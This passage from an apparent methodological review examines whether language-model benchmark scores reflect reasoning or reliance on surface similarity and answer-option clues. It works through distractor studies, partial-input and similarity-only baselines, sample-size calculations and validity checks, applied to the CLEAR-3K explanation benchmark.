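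How easily related distractors mislead a person may also depend on the task. Kucwaj, Ociepka and Chuderski (2022), in *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning*, compared several kinds of distractor. In four-word analogies, distractors related to the third word misled people most. But the sources of distraction in these analogies were virtually unrelated to those in analogies between scenes. Models may vary in the same way, so one that resists related distractors on one benchmark may not resist them on another.

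### Language models on the same analogies

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), a version of GPT-3 scored slightly lower than the students but in the same range. Like them, it did worse on far analogies than on near ones, where its odds of a right answer were about three times as high. Webb and colleagues took the option with the higher average probability as the model's answer. This method may itself favor related distractors, because a word like "hive" could be likely after "bee" whatever the analogy.

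Petersen and van der Plas tested simpler models and reported accuracy for each combination. FastText gives every word a fixed vector. To solve an analogy, they subtracted the second word's vector from the first's, did the same for the other pair, and chose the option for which the two differences had the higher cosine similarity. They used the same method with BERT, before and after training it on other analogies. The figures are percentages:

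| Model | Near, more related distractor | Near, less related | Far, more related | Far, less related |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastText | 77 | 87 | 50 | 67 |
| BERT before training | 50 | 57 | 53 | 50 |
| BERT after training | 71 | 79 | 64 | 61 |

FastText, used here to solve analogies by subtracting word vectors, lost 10 percentage points of accuracy in near analogies and 17 in far ones when the distractors were more related. College students had similar drops of 7 and 15 points. Each combination has only 30 questions, so a 10-point difference is three questions. After training, BERT showed no such effect in far analogies, but it was much less accurate than the students overall.

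If similarity affecting a model's answers showed that the model can't be reasoning, the same argument would show that the students weren't reasoning either. If the students instead reason on most questions and rely on relatedness for the rest, the claim about models also becomes a matter of degree, and supporting it requires estimating how often models rely on relatedness. It also matters how well models do when relatedness points to the wrong answer. The students still got about 78 per cent of those questions right, while the closest-word rule would get almost none right.

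A distractor can also keep a model from using information it is able to use. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a classic puzzle about destroying a tumor with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution when it was first given a story about a general who splits up an army to attack a fortress, but not when that story came with two irrelevant ones. It found the solution again when prompted to consider the earlier stories. People show the same pattern.

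### Scores below chance

Scores below chance are better evidence that a model answers by relatedness than scores near chance. On questions with two options, a model that doesn't understand the task should score about 50 per cent. If it scores well below that, something is drawing it toward the wrong option.

*ARN* (2023) tests whether models can match a story to another with the same underlying pattern. When the right story also resembled the original on the surface, people scored 97.9 per cent on average and models 75.0 per cent. GPT-4 was close to people on these questions but scored below chance when the right story had little surface resemblance to the original. Surface similarity probably misled the models, but they also had trouble recognizing the deeper match. They did much worse even when neither option resembled the original on the surface, so that similarity gave them little reason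 to prefer the wrong one.

When the right story resembled the original, making the distractor similar too lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 76.9 per cent to 73.2 per cent. People's accuracy also fell as distractors became more similar, but less than the models' did.

Webb and colleagues used story questions in which both options contain the same kinds of events as the original story, but only one has the same causal structure, so surface resemblance favors neither option. Students clearly outperformed GPT-3 on these questions, and 15 of the 54 students got every one right. In an initial test, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3, choosing the right story almost every time when the characters and objects were similar to those in the original and fairly reliably when they weren't. This suggests that GPT-4 could often follow causal structure when similarity did not favor the wrong story, though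 the two sets of stories may differ in difficulty.

### Related text added to a question

Distractors can also be passages in the prompt instead of wrong options. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting text to 2,766 questions from 11 benchmarks, on subjects such as contest mathematics, graduate-level science, social bias and customer service. They tested each question without a distractor, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with a "hard negative", a text that looks relevant but doesn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many of the hard negatives and checked that they neither changed the answer nor gave it away.

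Hard negatives lowered the seven models' average scores by 30 to 81 per cent. These are harmonic means, however, which give the most weight to a model's lowest scores. The worst affected model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored 0.8 on a set of retail customer service tasks, and this one score largely explains why its harmonic mean over all 11 benchmarks fell to 6.3. Its ordinary average with hard negatives is 26.8. Ordinary averages of the published scores give a less dramatic picture:

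| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Hard negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 26.8 |

Hard negatives lowered every model's score by 15 to 24 points. Random documents lowered scores by 6 to 14 points, so some of the drop comes from adding any text at all.

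Stronger models resisted distractors better only in relative terms. The four strongest lost 21 to 29 per cent of their scores and the three weakest lost 36 to 45 per cent, but the losses in points were about the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average without distractors, lost the most points.

The averages also combine very different results from different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84 to 33 per cent on questions that require combining several documents. On contest mathematics it fell only from 88 to 83 per cent, and random documents did slightly more harm than hard negatives. On the same mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76 to 41 per cent with hard negatives.

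Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each question and its distractors and sorted the pairs into five bands. From the least to the most similar band, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer on average. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so distractor length alone doesn't explain the extra reasoning.

But the bands mix all three kinds of distractor. The most similar band is probably mostly hard negatives, which are designed to look helpful, and the least similar band mostly random text. Similarity therefore varies with whether the text was designed to look helpful. A better comparison would repeat the same question with hard negatives of differing similarity.

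Even a clean result of that kind would show only that related text lowers accuracy. For most of these questions, the distractor isn't one of the possible answers, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model chose the most related option. The longer reasoning is also a little surprising if models answer by quick matching. Lee and colleagues suggest that models use the extra reasoning to check whether the distractor is relevant. The questions with more similar distractors may also have happened to be harder, which would lengthen the reasoning and lower accuracy.

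In a separate test, they gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details. One problem about a cat and a dog included a statement about the probability that the animals had certain weights. The model's attention weights, which govern how much each word influences its processing of the others, were higher for the irrelevant words when it answered wrongly. This is consistent with those words causing the errors, but the model might also give them more attention when it is already going wrong for another reason.

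### Wrong options that resemble the right answer

A wrong option can also resemble the right answer instead of the question. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models playing a character stick to what that character could know. A model playing Shakespeare should decline to say who taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of a television drama, to play chess. When the model plays Harmon herself, the right answer is "Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at the orphanage", and one of the wrong options replaces the custodian with a librarian.

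Han and colleagues measured how similar the distractors were to the right answer and compared accuracy on the fifth of questions with the most similar distractors and the fifth with the least similar:

| Model | Most similar fifth | Least similar fifth | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 49.7 | 66.0 | 16.3 |
| Mistral | 51.2 | 57.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.8 | 67.4 | 7.6 |
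| GPT-4o | 76.0 | 80.4 | 4.4 |
| "GPT-5o mini" | 69.4 | 78.8 | 9.4 |

They conclude that close distractors consistently make the test harder. All the differences are in that direction, but most may be due to chance. The comparison seems to cover questions like the one to Harmon, since GPT-4o got only 19 per cent right on questions like the one to Shakespeare. If so, each fifth of the 736 Harmon-type questions would contain about 147, and only Llama's difference would be clearly larger than chance would explain.

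The effect doesn't shrink steadily as models get stronger. The model listed as "GPT-5o mini", presumably GPT-5-mini, has a larger difference than GPT-4o. Han and colleagues include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in their main results but not in the similarity comparison.

These results are weak evidence of whether answers were chosen by relatedness, as are results from any measure of closeness to the right answer. Telling the custodian from the librarian takes more exact knowledge than rejecting another distractor, a famous author of chess books.

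### Which wrong proverb models choose

It is more informative to look at which wrong options a model chooses. Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, gave 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters a short scenario and asked which of four proverbs fitted it. One scenario in Japanese is about a mathematics teacher who checks exam papers twice for misprints. The right proverb is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing", which recommends caution. Each question has three kinds of distractor:

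- a proverb from the same group of themes, here "An inch ahead is darkness"
- the proverb from outside that group that an embedding model scores as most similar to the right one, up to a limit, here "Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell"
- a proverb from another group chosen at random, here "Ten people, ten colors"

If models chose among the wrong options at random, each kind would account for a third of the errors. The actual shares, in per cent, were close to that:

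| Distractor | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most similar from outside the group | 34.4 | 32.9 | 34.2 |
| Same group | 31.2 | 34.7 | 35.8 |
| Random | 26.9 | 32.4 | 30.1 |

In Arabic and Japanese, models chose the random proverb least often, but only by a small margin. (The Arabic shares add up to only 92.5 per cent.) In Amharic, most models were near chance overall, and the kind of distractor made little difference.

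Haj Ahmed and Grissom found that the pattern was sharper in more capable models. In Arabic, the similar proverb's share of errors was 16.2 points higher than the random proverb's for Gemma 3 27B, while the smallest Gemma model spread its errors evenly. These shares don't show how often similarity misled each model, because they leave out how many errors it made. Gemma 3 27B got only 30 per cent of the Arabic questions wrong. Given the 16.2-point gap, the similar proverb can have accounted for at most 58 per cent of those errors, or about 17 per cent of all questions. The smallest model got about three quarters of the questions wrong, so it chose the similar proverb about 25 per cent of the time. The stronger model therefore chose similar proverbs less often than the smallest model did, and its choices of random proverbs were reduced even more.

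The test also shows how often models agree on a wrong answer. For each question, Haj Ahmed and Grissom calculated the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular distractor. They compare the averages with 0.33, the figure for errors spread evenly over three options. But the most popular option usually gets more than a third of a small number of random choices. If only two models are wrong and both choose at random, the expected share is 0.67. The average accuracies give a rough idea of how many of the 14 models were wrong on a typical question, and so of what chance alone would produce:

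| Language | Models wrong per question, on average | Reported share | Share expected from random choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 6.4 | 0.652 | about 0.54 |
| Amharic | 9.8 | 0.527 | about 0.49 |
| Japanese | 4.4 | 0.616 | about 0.59 |

The last column is approximate because the number of wrong models varies by question. Models clearly tended to make the same errors in Arabic, but there is little sign of this in the other two languages. Shared errors could also have a cause other than similarity, since a proverb from the same group may fit the scenario nearly as well as the official answer, and several models could choose it for that reason.

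### Evidence on newer models

Most of these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Related material still seems to affect some newer systems. GPT-5-mini, for example, accepted about a third of the merely related pairs in CLEAR-3K. The large models in Caliper also did worse without familiar names, but in the main experiments they had to answer without written reasoning.

More recently, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol for conformity, the tendency to go along with other people's wrong answers, using options that varied in how close they were in meaning to the expected answer. When the expected answer was "unceasing", the model shifted toward "ongoing" by 45 to 64 points, depending on the condition, but did not shift toward "limited" at all. It also moved from "astonishing" toward "impressive" by up to 33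 points. Distant options had little or no effect in most cases, though the model moved from "bare" toward "full" by up to 6 points.

A model released in 2026 can still choose a wrong answer that is close in meaning to the right one, at least under pressure to conform. But "ongoing" is nearly right when the correct answer is "unceasing", so a model that fully understood both words might accept "ongoing" under pressure and still reject "limited".

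## Checks to pass before a score is read as reasoning

Merely related statements mislead people as well as models, so no benchmark can rule out their influence entirely. But designers can measure how high a model could score without judging any explanations, and publish that score alongside models' actual scores. Most of the checks below need no new questions.

### Answering without the question

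A partial-input baseline is a model that answers with part of each item missing. In a multiple-choice test, it usually gets the options but not the question. If it scores clearly above chance, some of the answers can be identified from the options alone.

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) ran this check on COPA in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*. COPA is the test of everyday causes and effects on which a similarity score alone got 66.8 per cent. One item has the premise "The stain came out of the shirt" and two possible causes, "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt". The team trained RoBERTa on the alternatives without the premises, and it averaged 59.6 per cent on the test items, where guessing would give 50.

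Common words explain part of this. In 106 of the 500 training items, only one alternative contains the word "a", and that alternative is right 57.5 per cent of the time. Only one alternative contains "the" in 85 items, and it is right in 38.8 per cent of them, so "the" suggests a wrong answer. A model that chose the alternative with "a" in those 106 items and guessed on the rest would get only 51.6 per cent of the training items right. Using the five most common clues together would raise this to about 57 per cent if each applied to different items.

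To remove the clues, five people wrote a second premise for each training item that makes the other alternative right, such as "The shirt did not have a hole anymore". In the resulting training set, Balanced COPA, every alternative is right once and wrong once, so a model that ignores the premise has nothing to learn. The test items stayed the same. The team called 190 of them easy, because RoBERTa had got them right without the premise in all three runs, and the other 310 hard. The figures are percentages of right answers:

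| Model | Training data | Easy items | Hard items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Original COPA | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Half of Balanced COPA | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT | Balanced COPA | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa | Original COPA | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | Half of Balanced COPA | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA | 88.9 | 89.0 |

BERT had evidently used the clues, since training it on half of Balanced COPA, which is as large as the original training set, cut its advantage on the easy items from 12 points to 4. But its accuracy on the hard items rose by less than a point. Most of the improvement there came only with the full set, which is twice as large.

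A test of explanations can contain much stronger clues. In Commonsense Explanation, a model is given a false statement such as "He drinks apple" and chooses among three reasons why it makes no sense. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on the reasons alone, and it got 85.4 per cent right, compared with 93.8 per cent when the statement was included. The best clue was the word "not", as in "Apple can not be drunk", presumably because people tend to use it when explaining why something is impossible.

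Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, ran the same check on newer benchmarks, training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone. The last column of the table corrects for guessing. It is the share of items that the model could solve without the question if it guessed on all the others, or (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance):

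| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA | 50 | 59.6 | 19 |
| Commonsense Explanation | 33 | 85.4 | 78 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, and these options seem to have added clues. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Its designers reduced the accuracy that models reach when prompted with the options, without training. But after training, Qwen3-4B scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it got 87 per cent.

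A partial-input baseline should therefore include training on items from the same benchmark. Without this training, Qwen3-4B got only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro. But a trained baseline can learn clues that an ordinary model has had no chance to learn, so a high score shows that the clues exist but does not show that any particular model uses them.

Chandak and colleagues recommend leaving out the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the official one. On a set of mathematics problems, even a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based grader. Matching would be hard for explanations, because a question like "Why is the road slippery?" has many right answers. If the only official answer were "Ice covers the road", the matching model might reject an answer about frozen rain.

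### Working out the missing question

A high score from the answer options alone, without the question, doesn't always mean that a test is flawed, because the model may have inferred the question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might pick the can after inferring that the question is probably about recycling, which requires some of the knowledge the question is meant to test.

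BenchMarker is a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. It has three models answer from the options alone and guess the question, then has another model judge whether the guess matches the real one. It flags an item as having a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models got 83 per cent right from the options alone, but only 6 per cent of items were flagged. Removing flagged items from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

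The 6 per cent figure may be too low. A model could choose an option for its style and then make up a question to fit, and if that option was correct, its question would often be close to the original. Balepur and colleagues also found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA online, so the models may have remembered some questions instead of inferring them. The judging is also uncertain, because the best judge agreed with people on only 82 per cent of a validation sample.

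A more direct check is to test whether models rely on the options when they can also see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to do this. They searched six collections of commonsense questions for pairs in which each question's right answer was a wrong option for the other. In one pair, both questions have the options "the sun" and "rain". One question is about what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other is about what increases moisture.

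The two questions in each pair have the same two options but different correct answers, so a model that always picks the same option for a pair gets exactly half of the questions right. The model also can't infer from the options alone which of the two questions is being asked.

Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 open models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models' ranking was nearly the same as on the original collections. Only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed places (a Kendall's tau of 0.91 or 0.88), depending on the number of worked examples. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the models don't owe their ranks to clues in the options. But the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on such clues to the same degree, which pair accuracy would reveal.

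For assertion-reason questions, the equivalent check is to train one model on the reasons alone and another on the assertions alone, using pairs in which both statements are true. Either statement alone could contain clues to whether the reason explains the assertion. For example, reasons that state a general rule, like the one about linear pairs of angles, may explain their assertions more often than reasons that state an isolated fact. The benchmark passes if both models have an MCC close to 0 on new pairs.

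### A rule that uses only similarity

A model that sees only the reason cannot compare it with the assertion, so partial-input baselines don't detect a similarity shortcut. That takes a similarity-only baseline. The similarity cutoff has to come from one set of items and the reported score from another. Here is an invented example with cosines for eight pairs in each set:

| | Explanatory pairs | Related pairs | Right with a cutoff of 0.565 |
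| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items used to choose the cutoff | 0.70, 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 | 0.66, 0.55, 0.50, 0.41 | 6 of 8 |
| Held-out items | 0.68, 0.57, 0.52, 0.47 | 0.61, 0.59, 0.54, 0.44 | 4 of 8 |

No other cutoff gets more than five of the first eight pairs right, but this one does no better than guessing on new pairs. With real data, researchers usually divide the items into five parts, choose the cutoff on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Items from the same textbook chapter should stay in the same part, since they may share statements.

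The average of explanatory accuracy and rejection accuracy is a better target for the cutoff than plain accuracy. Maximizing it would put the cutoff at about 0.57, and the rule would get about 58 per cent of each kind of pair right. A cutoff chosen for plain accuracy would be so low that the rule accepted about nine pairs in ten, judging by the published averages, because most of the CLEAR-3K pairs with two true statements are explanatory.

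A stronger version uses a small regression to combine several measures, such as the cosine from two embedding models, word overlap and the length of each statement. A model passes if it clearly outperforms the rule overall and does much better than chance on the pairs that the rule gets wrong. The better models on CLEAR-3K would probably pass, since their MCC is 0.55 and the calculated MCC for a cutoff rule is about 0.16. Passing shows that the measured kinds of similarity cannot account for most of a model's score, though similarity may still affect it.

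*EgoExo-Next* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity-only baseline for a vision test. A model gets frames from a video and picks which of four images shows what happens next. The wrong images come from earlier or later in the same video. The baseline picks the image whose embedding is closest to that of the last frame. It scored 26.5 per cent with both embedding models, CLIP and DINO, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With 1,899 questions, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

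CLIP scored 29 per cent when one of the four images came from later in the video and 24 per cent when all four did. Using wrong images from later in the video seems to have removed the small advantage similarity gave. In the hardest type of question, the video is from a first-person view and the options show the scene from outside. GPT-6 got about 60 per cent of these right, while both similarity rules scored below 26 per cent.

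Li and colleagues also tested five models on partial input. On the full benchmark, average accuracy fell from 40.7 to 26.3 per cent when the models saw only the options. On questions about what happens next, the models got 40.6 per cent with all the frames in order, 35.6 per cent with the last frame alone and 31.7 per cent with the frames shuffled. Shuffling lowered accuracy more than removing all the earlier frames did, probably because the models could no longer tell which frame came last. The drop from shuffling therefore exaggerates how much the models use the order of events.

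None of these baselines involved training, so EgoExo-Next has not had the kind of check that GoldenSwag failed. A trained model might find clues in the options that CLIP and DINO miss.

### Facts, unreadable answers and a preference for yes

CLEAR-3K needs one more baseline, a rule that checks facts but not explanations. Suppose it knows whether every statement is true and accepts all pairs without a falsehood. On the whole collection, it accepts all 1,177 explanatory pairs, wrongly accepts the 718 related ones and rejects the other 1,113. Its MCC is

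(1,177 × 1,113 − 718 × 0) / √(1,895 × 1,177 × 1,831 × 1,113) ≈ 0.61

The best models have an overall MCC of 0.66, so an overall MCC in the 0.60s is hardly any evidence that a model recognizes explanations. When both statements in a pair are true, the rule always predicts yes, so its MCC on those pairs is 0. Liu and colleagues report results for these pairs separately, and those are the figures to use.

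Even then, MCC should be reported with the accuracy on each class, because it depends on the mix of classes in the test. With Qwen3-32B's accuracies, the MCC would be 0.55 on a test with equal numbers of explanatory and merely related pairs, but 0.34 if one pair in ten were explanatory. A reader who has both accuracies can recalculate the MCC for any mix.

Designers can also check for a preference for the word "yes" or "no" by asking whether the reason fails to explain the assertion. A model passes if it answers "yes" to one version of the question and "no" to the other. A model that passes could still wrongly accept reasons that are related to the assertion but don't explain it.

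Some errors come from the required answer format rather than the task. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of the benchmarks in their review require a structured format, which can be difficult for models. CLEAR-3K is one of these, since a model must put its yes or no in a small piece of code. The similarity matrices for Qwen3-8B add up to 2,984 pairs instead of 3,008. The missing 24 are presumably unreadable answers, too few to matter here. The number could be much larger for weaker models, so benchmark developers should report it and state whether unreadable answers count as wrong.

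### Agreement on the hardest pairs

High overall agreement on the labels can hide disagreement about the pairs that matter most. In CLEAR-3K, two teachers agreed with the answer key on 96 per cent of a random sample. They could have reached that figure by agreeing on 99 per cent of the other questions and only 85 per cent of the related pairs, which make up just under a quarter of the collection:

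0.24 × 0.85 + 0.76 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96

This split is plausible, given where most of their disagreements lay. That many wrong labels could affect comparisons that depend on a few dozen related pairs.

The sample of 300 probably contained only about 72 related pairs. If agreement on these was 85 per cent, the margin of error is about 8 points. To reduce that to 5 points, people who can't see the answer key would have to label about 200 related pairs from scratch, as in the news task.

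Items written to defeat a shortcut need checking too. For Balanced COPA, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues gave crowd workers 100 original items and 100 from the balanced set. The majority answer was right for all the original items and 97 per cent of the balanced ones, but chance-corrected agreement between workers fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The new wrong options in MMLU-Pro caused more serious problems. According to BenchMarker's judges, the share of questions with more than one right answer rose from 10 per cent in MMLU to 22 per cent. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the official answer is "zero", and the equivalent "does not change" counts as wrong.

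A human score helps to interpret a model's errors. Qwen3-32B accepts 31 per cent of the merely related pairs in CLEAR-3K as explanations. If students who know the material accept 5 per cent, the model has a problem that they don't. If they accept 30 per cent, the pairs are probably ambiguous or the instructions unclear. For a fair comparison, people should answer the same yes-or-no question, with the same wording and mix of pairs.

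The way a benchmark selects its items can raise the human score. People scored 98.6 per cent on EgoExo-Next after its designers had revised or removed every question whose answer reviewers couldn't reliably identify. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it means that the near-perfect human accuracy comes partly from the selection and isn't independent evidence of how easy the task is for people.

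### How many pairs are enough

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on only 100 related non-explanatory pairs, of which it rejected 66. The 95 per cent margin of error for a share p of n items is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n] = 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 100) ≈ 0.093

The model's rejection accuracy could be between about 57 and 75 per cent. This range is narrow enough to show that the model accepts many related reasons, but it does not show whether similarity is the cause.

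To test for similarity, someone might split the 100 pairs into a more similar and a less similar half and compare the model's rejection accuracy. Suppose the true values are 61 per cent for the more similar half and 71 per cent for the less similar one. With 50 pairs in each half, the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 50 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 50) ≈ 0.185

A real difference of 10 points would usually be impossible to tell from chance. The table compares this sample with the 718 related pairs in the full collection:

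| Related pairs | Margin for a rejection accuracy of 66% | Margin for the difference between halves | Probability of detecting a 10-point difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9 points | 18 to 19 points | 19% |
| 718 | 3 to 4 points | 7 points | 81% |

Researchers usually aim for at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, so the full collection is just large enough to detect a difference of 10 points. A difference of that size is realistic because it matches the estimated gap between more and less similar related pairs for Phi-4-14B. To detect a 5-point difference, a benchmark would need about 2,800 related pairs.

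Splitting the pairs into halves by similarity loses information, because a cosine of 0.58 is grouped with one of 0.75. A regression on the similarity scores needs about a third fewer pairs if the scores are roughly normal and their effect is linear.

Small samples are a particular problem for checks that a benchmark passes when a model scores near chance. If a model trained on reasons alone gets 52 per cent on 100 balanced items, its true accuracy could be as high as 62 per cent, more than the 59.6 per cent that led to Balanced COPA. Designers should report the upper end of this range, not just that the result was "not significant".

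Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark justify its sample size and give a margin of error for its main scores. Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Agreement with other tests

Even a benchmark that passes all these checks might measure something narrower than explanation, such as skill at Indian school exams. Checking this requires scores on other tests. If CLEAR-3K measures explanation, models that do well on it should also do well on other tests of explanation (convergent validity), and its scores should agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

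Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, sarcasm and causal judgment. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and still 0.48 after adjusting for model size.

The study then looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain the scores. In a standard factor model, one factor explained 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks share, and it was closely related to model size. The study proposes an alternative in which size influences the abilities and the relationship between ability and score is curved. The two largest factors in this alternative explained 41 and 36 per cent.

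The study presents this as a way to separate size from ability. But the curve gave almost the same result without size, 41 and 37 per cent, so it seems to have split up the dominant factor.

The new method also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis slightly better than an existing one, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of the improvement came from a single task. The method is a promising way to study validity, but it doesn't yet provide a measure that a benchmark could report.

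CLEAR-3K tested 21 models, which is too few for this kind of analysis. If their scores correlated at 0.5 with scores on another explanation test, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they provide less information than 21 unrelated models would. It would be more practical to give many models several explanation tests, along with tests of factual knowledge and similarity in the same subjects.

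The review by Bean and colleagues ends with eight recommendations for benchmark designers:

- define the ability
- measure nothing else
- choose representative items
- acknowledge the limits of reused material
- check whether models have seen the items
- use statistics
- analyze errors
- justify the claim to validity

One suggested way to make a score measure only reasoning is to test any other knowledge the task requires and adjust for it. For CLEAR-3K, that would mean asking a model whether each statement is true before asking whether one explains the other.

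The review's percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts reading the same article, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. This hardly affects the finding that most articles omitted important comparisons. Only 32.4 per cent compared models with people, and 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others of its kind.

CLEAR-3K's questions come from textbooks, past exams and websites, so there is a serious risk that models have already seen them. Balepur and colleagues found that exam questions are often online as study aids. On MMLU, models correctly answered 85 per cent of the questions that were online and 75 per cent of the others, though the online questions may also have been easier. A model that has memorised the answers can tell explanations from related statements without reasoning about them. Searching for the questions online would show how many are exposed,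 and testing models on a few hundred newly written ones would show whether scores drop.

### The checks applied to CLEAR-3K

In this table, "met" means that the published work includes the check with an adequate result, and "unmet" means that the benchmark or its analysis falls short. "Unreported" means that there is no published result:

| Check | Verdict | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason alone and assertion alone | Unreported | Nobody has published a model trained on either |
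| Similar wording with opposite answers | Unmet | The collection includes no label-flipped pairs by design |
| Similarity-only rule fitted on held-out items | Unreported | The published averages imply an MCC of about 0.16 |
| Explanation separated from factual errors | Met | Separate results for pairs in which both statements are true |
| Accuracy on each class | Met | Explanatory and rejection accuracy for every model |
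| Reversed question to test for yes-bias | Unreported | |
| Agreement on related pairs | Unreported | Only the overall figure of 96 per cent |
| Human score under the same instructions | Unreported | The teachers checked labels and did not take the test |
| Enough related pairs to study similarity | Met for open models, unmet for GPT-5 models | 718 and 100 pairs |
| Margins of error for the main scores | Unreported | The published t-tests concern similarity and use synthetic data |
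| Earlier exposure to the questions | Unreported | Many come from public sources |
| Convergent validity | Unreported | No correlation with other tests of explanation |
| Discriminant validity | Unreported | No correlation with tests of similarity or factual knowledge |
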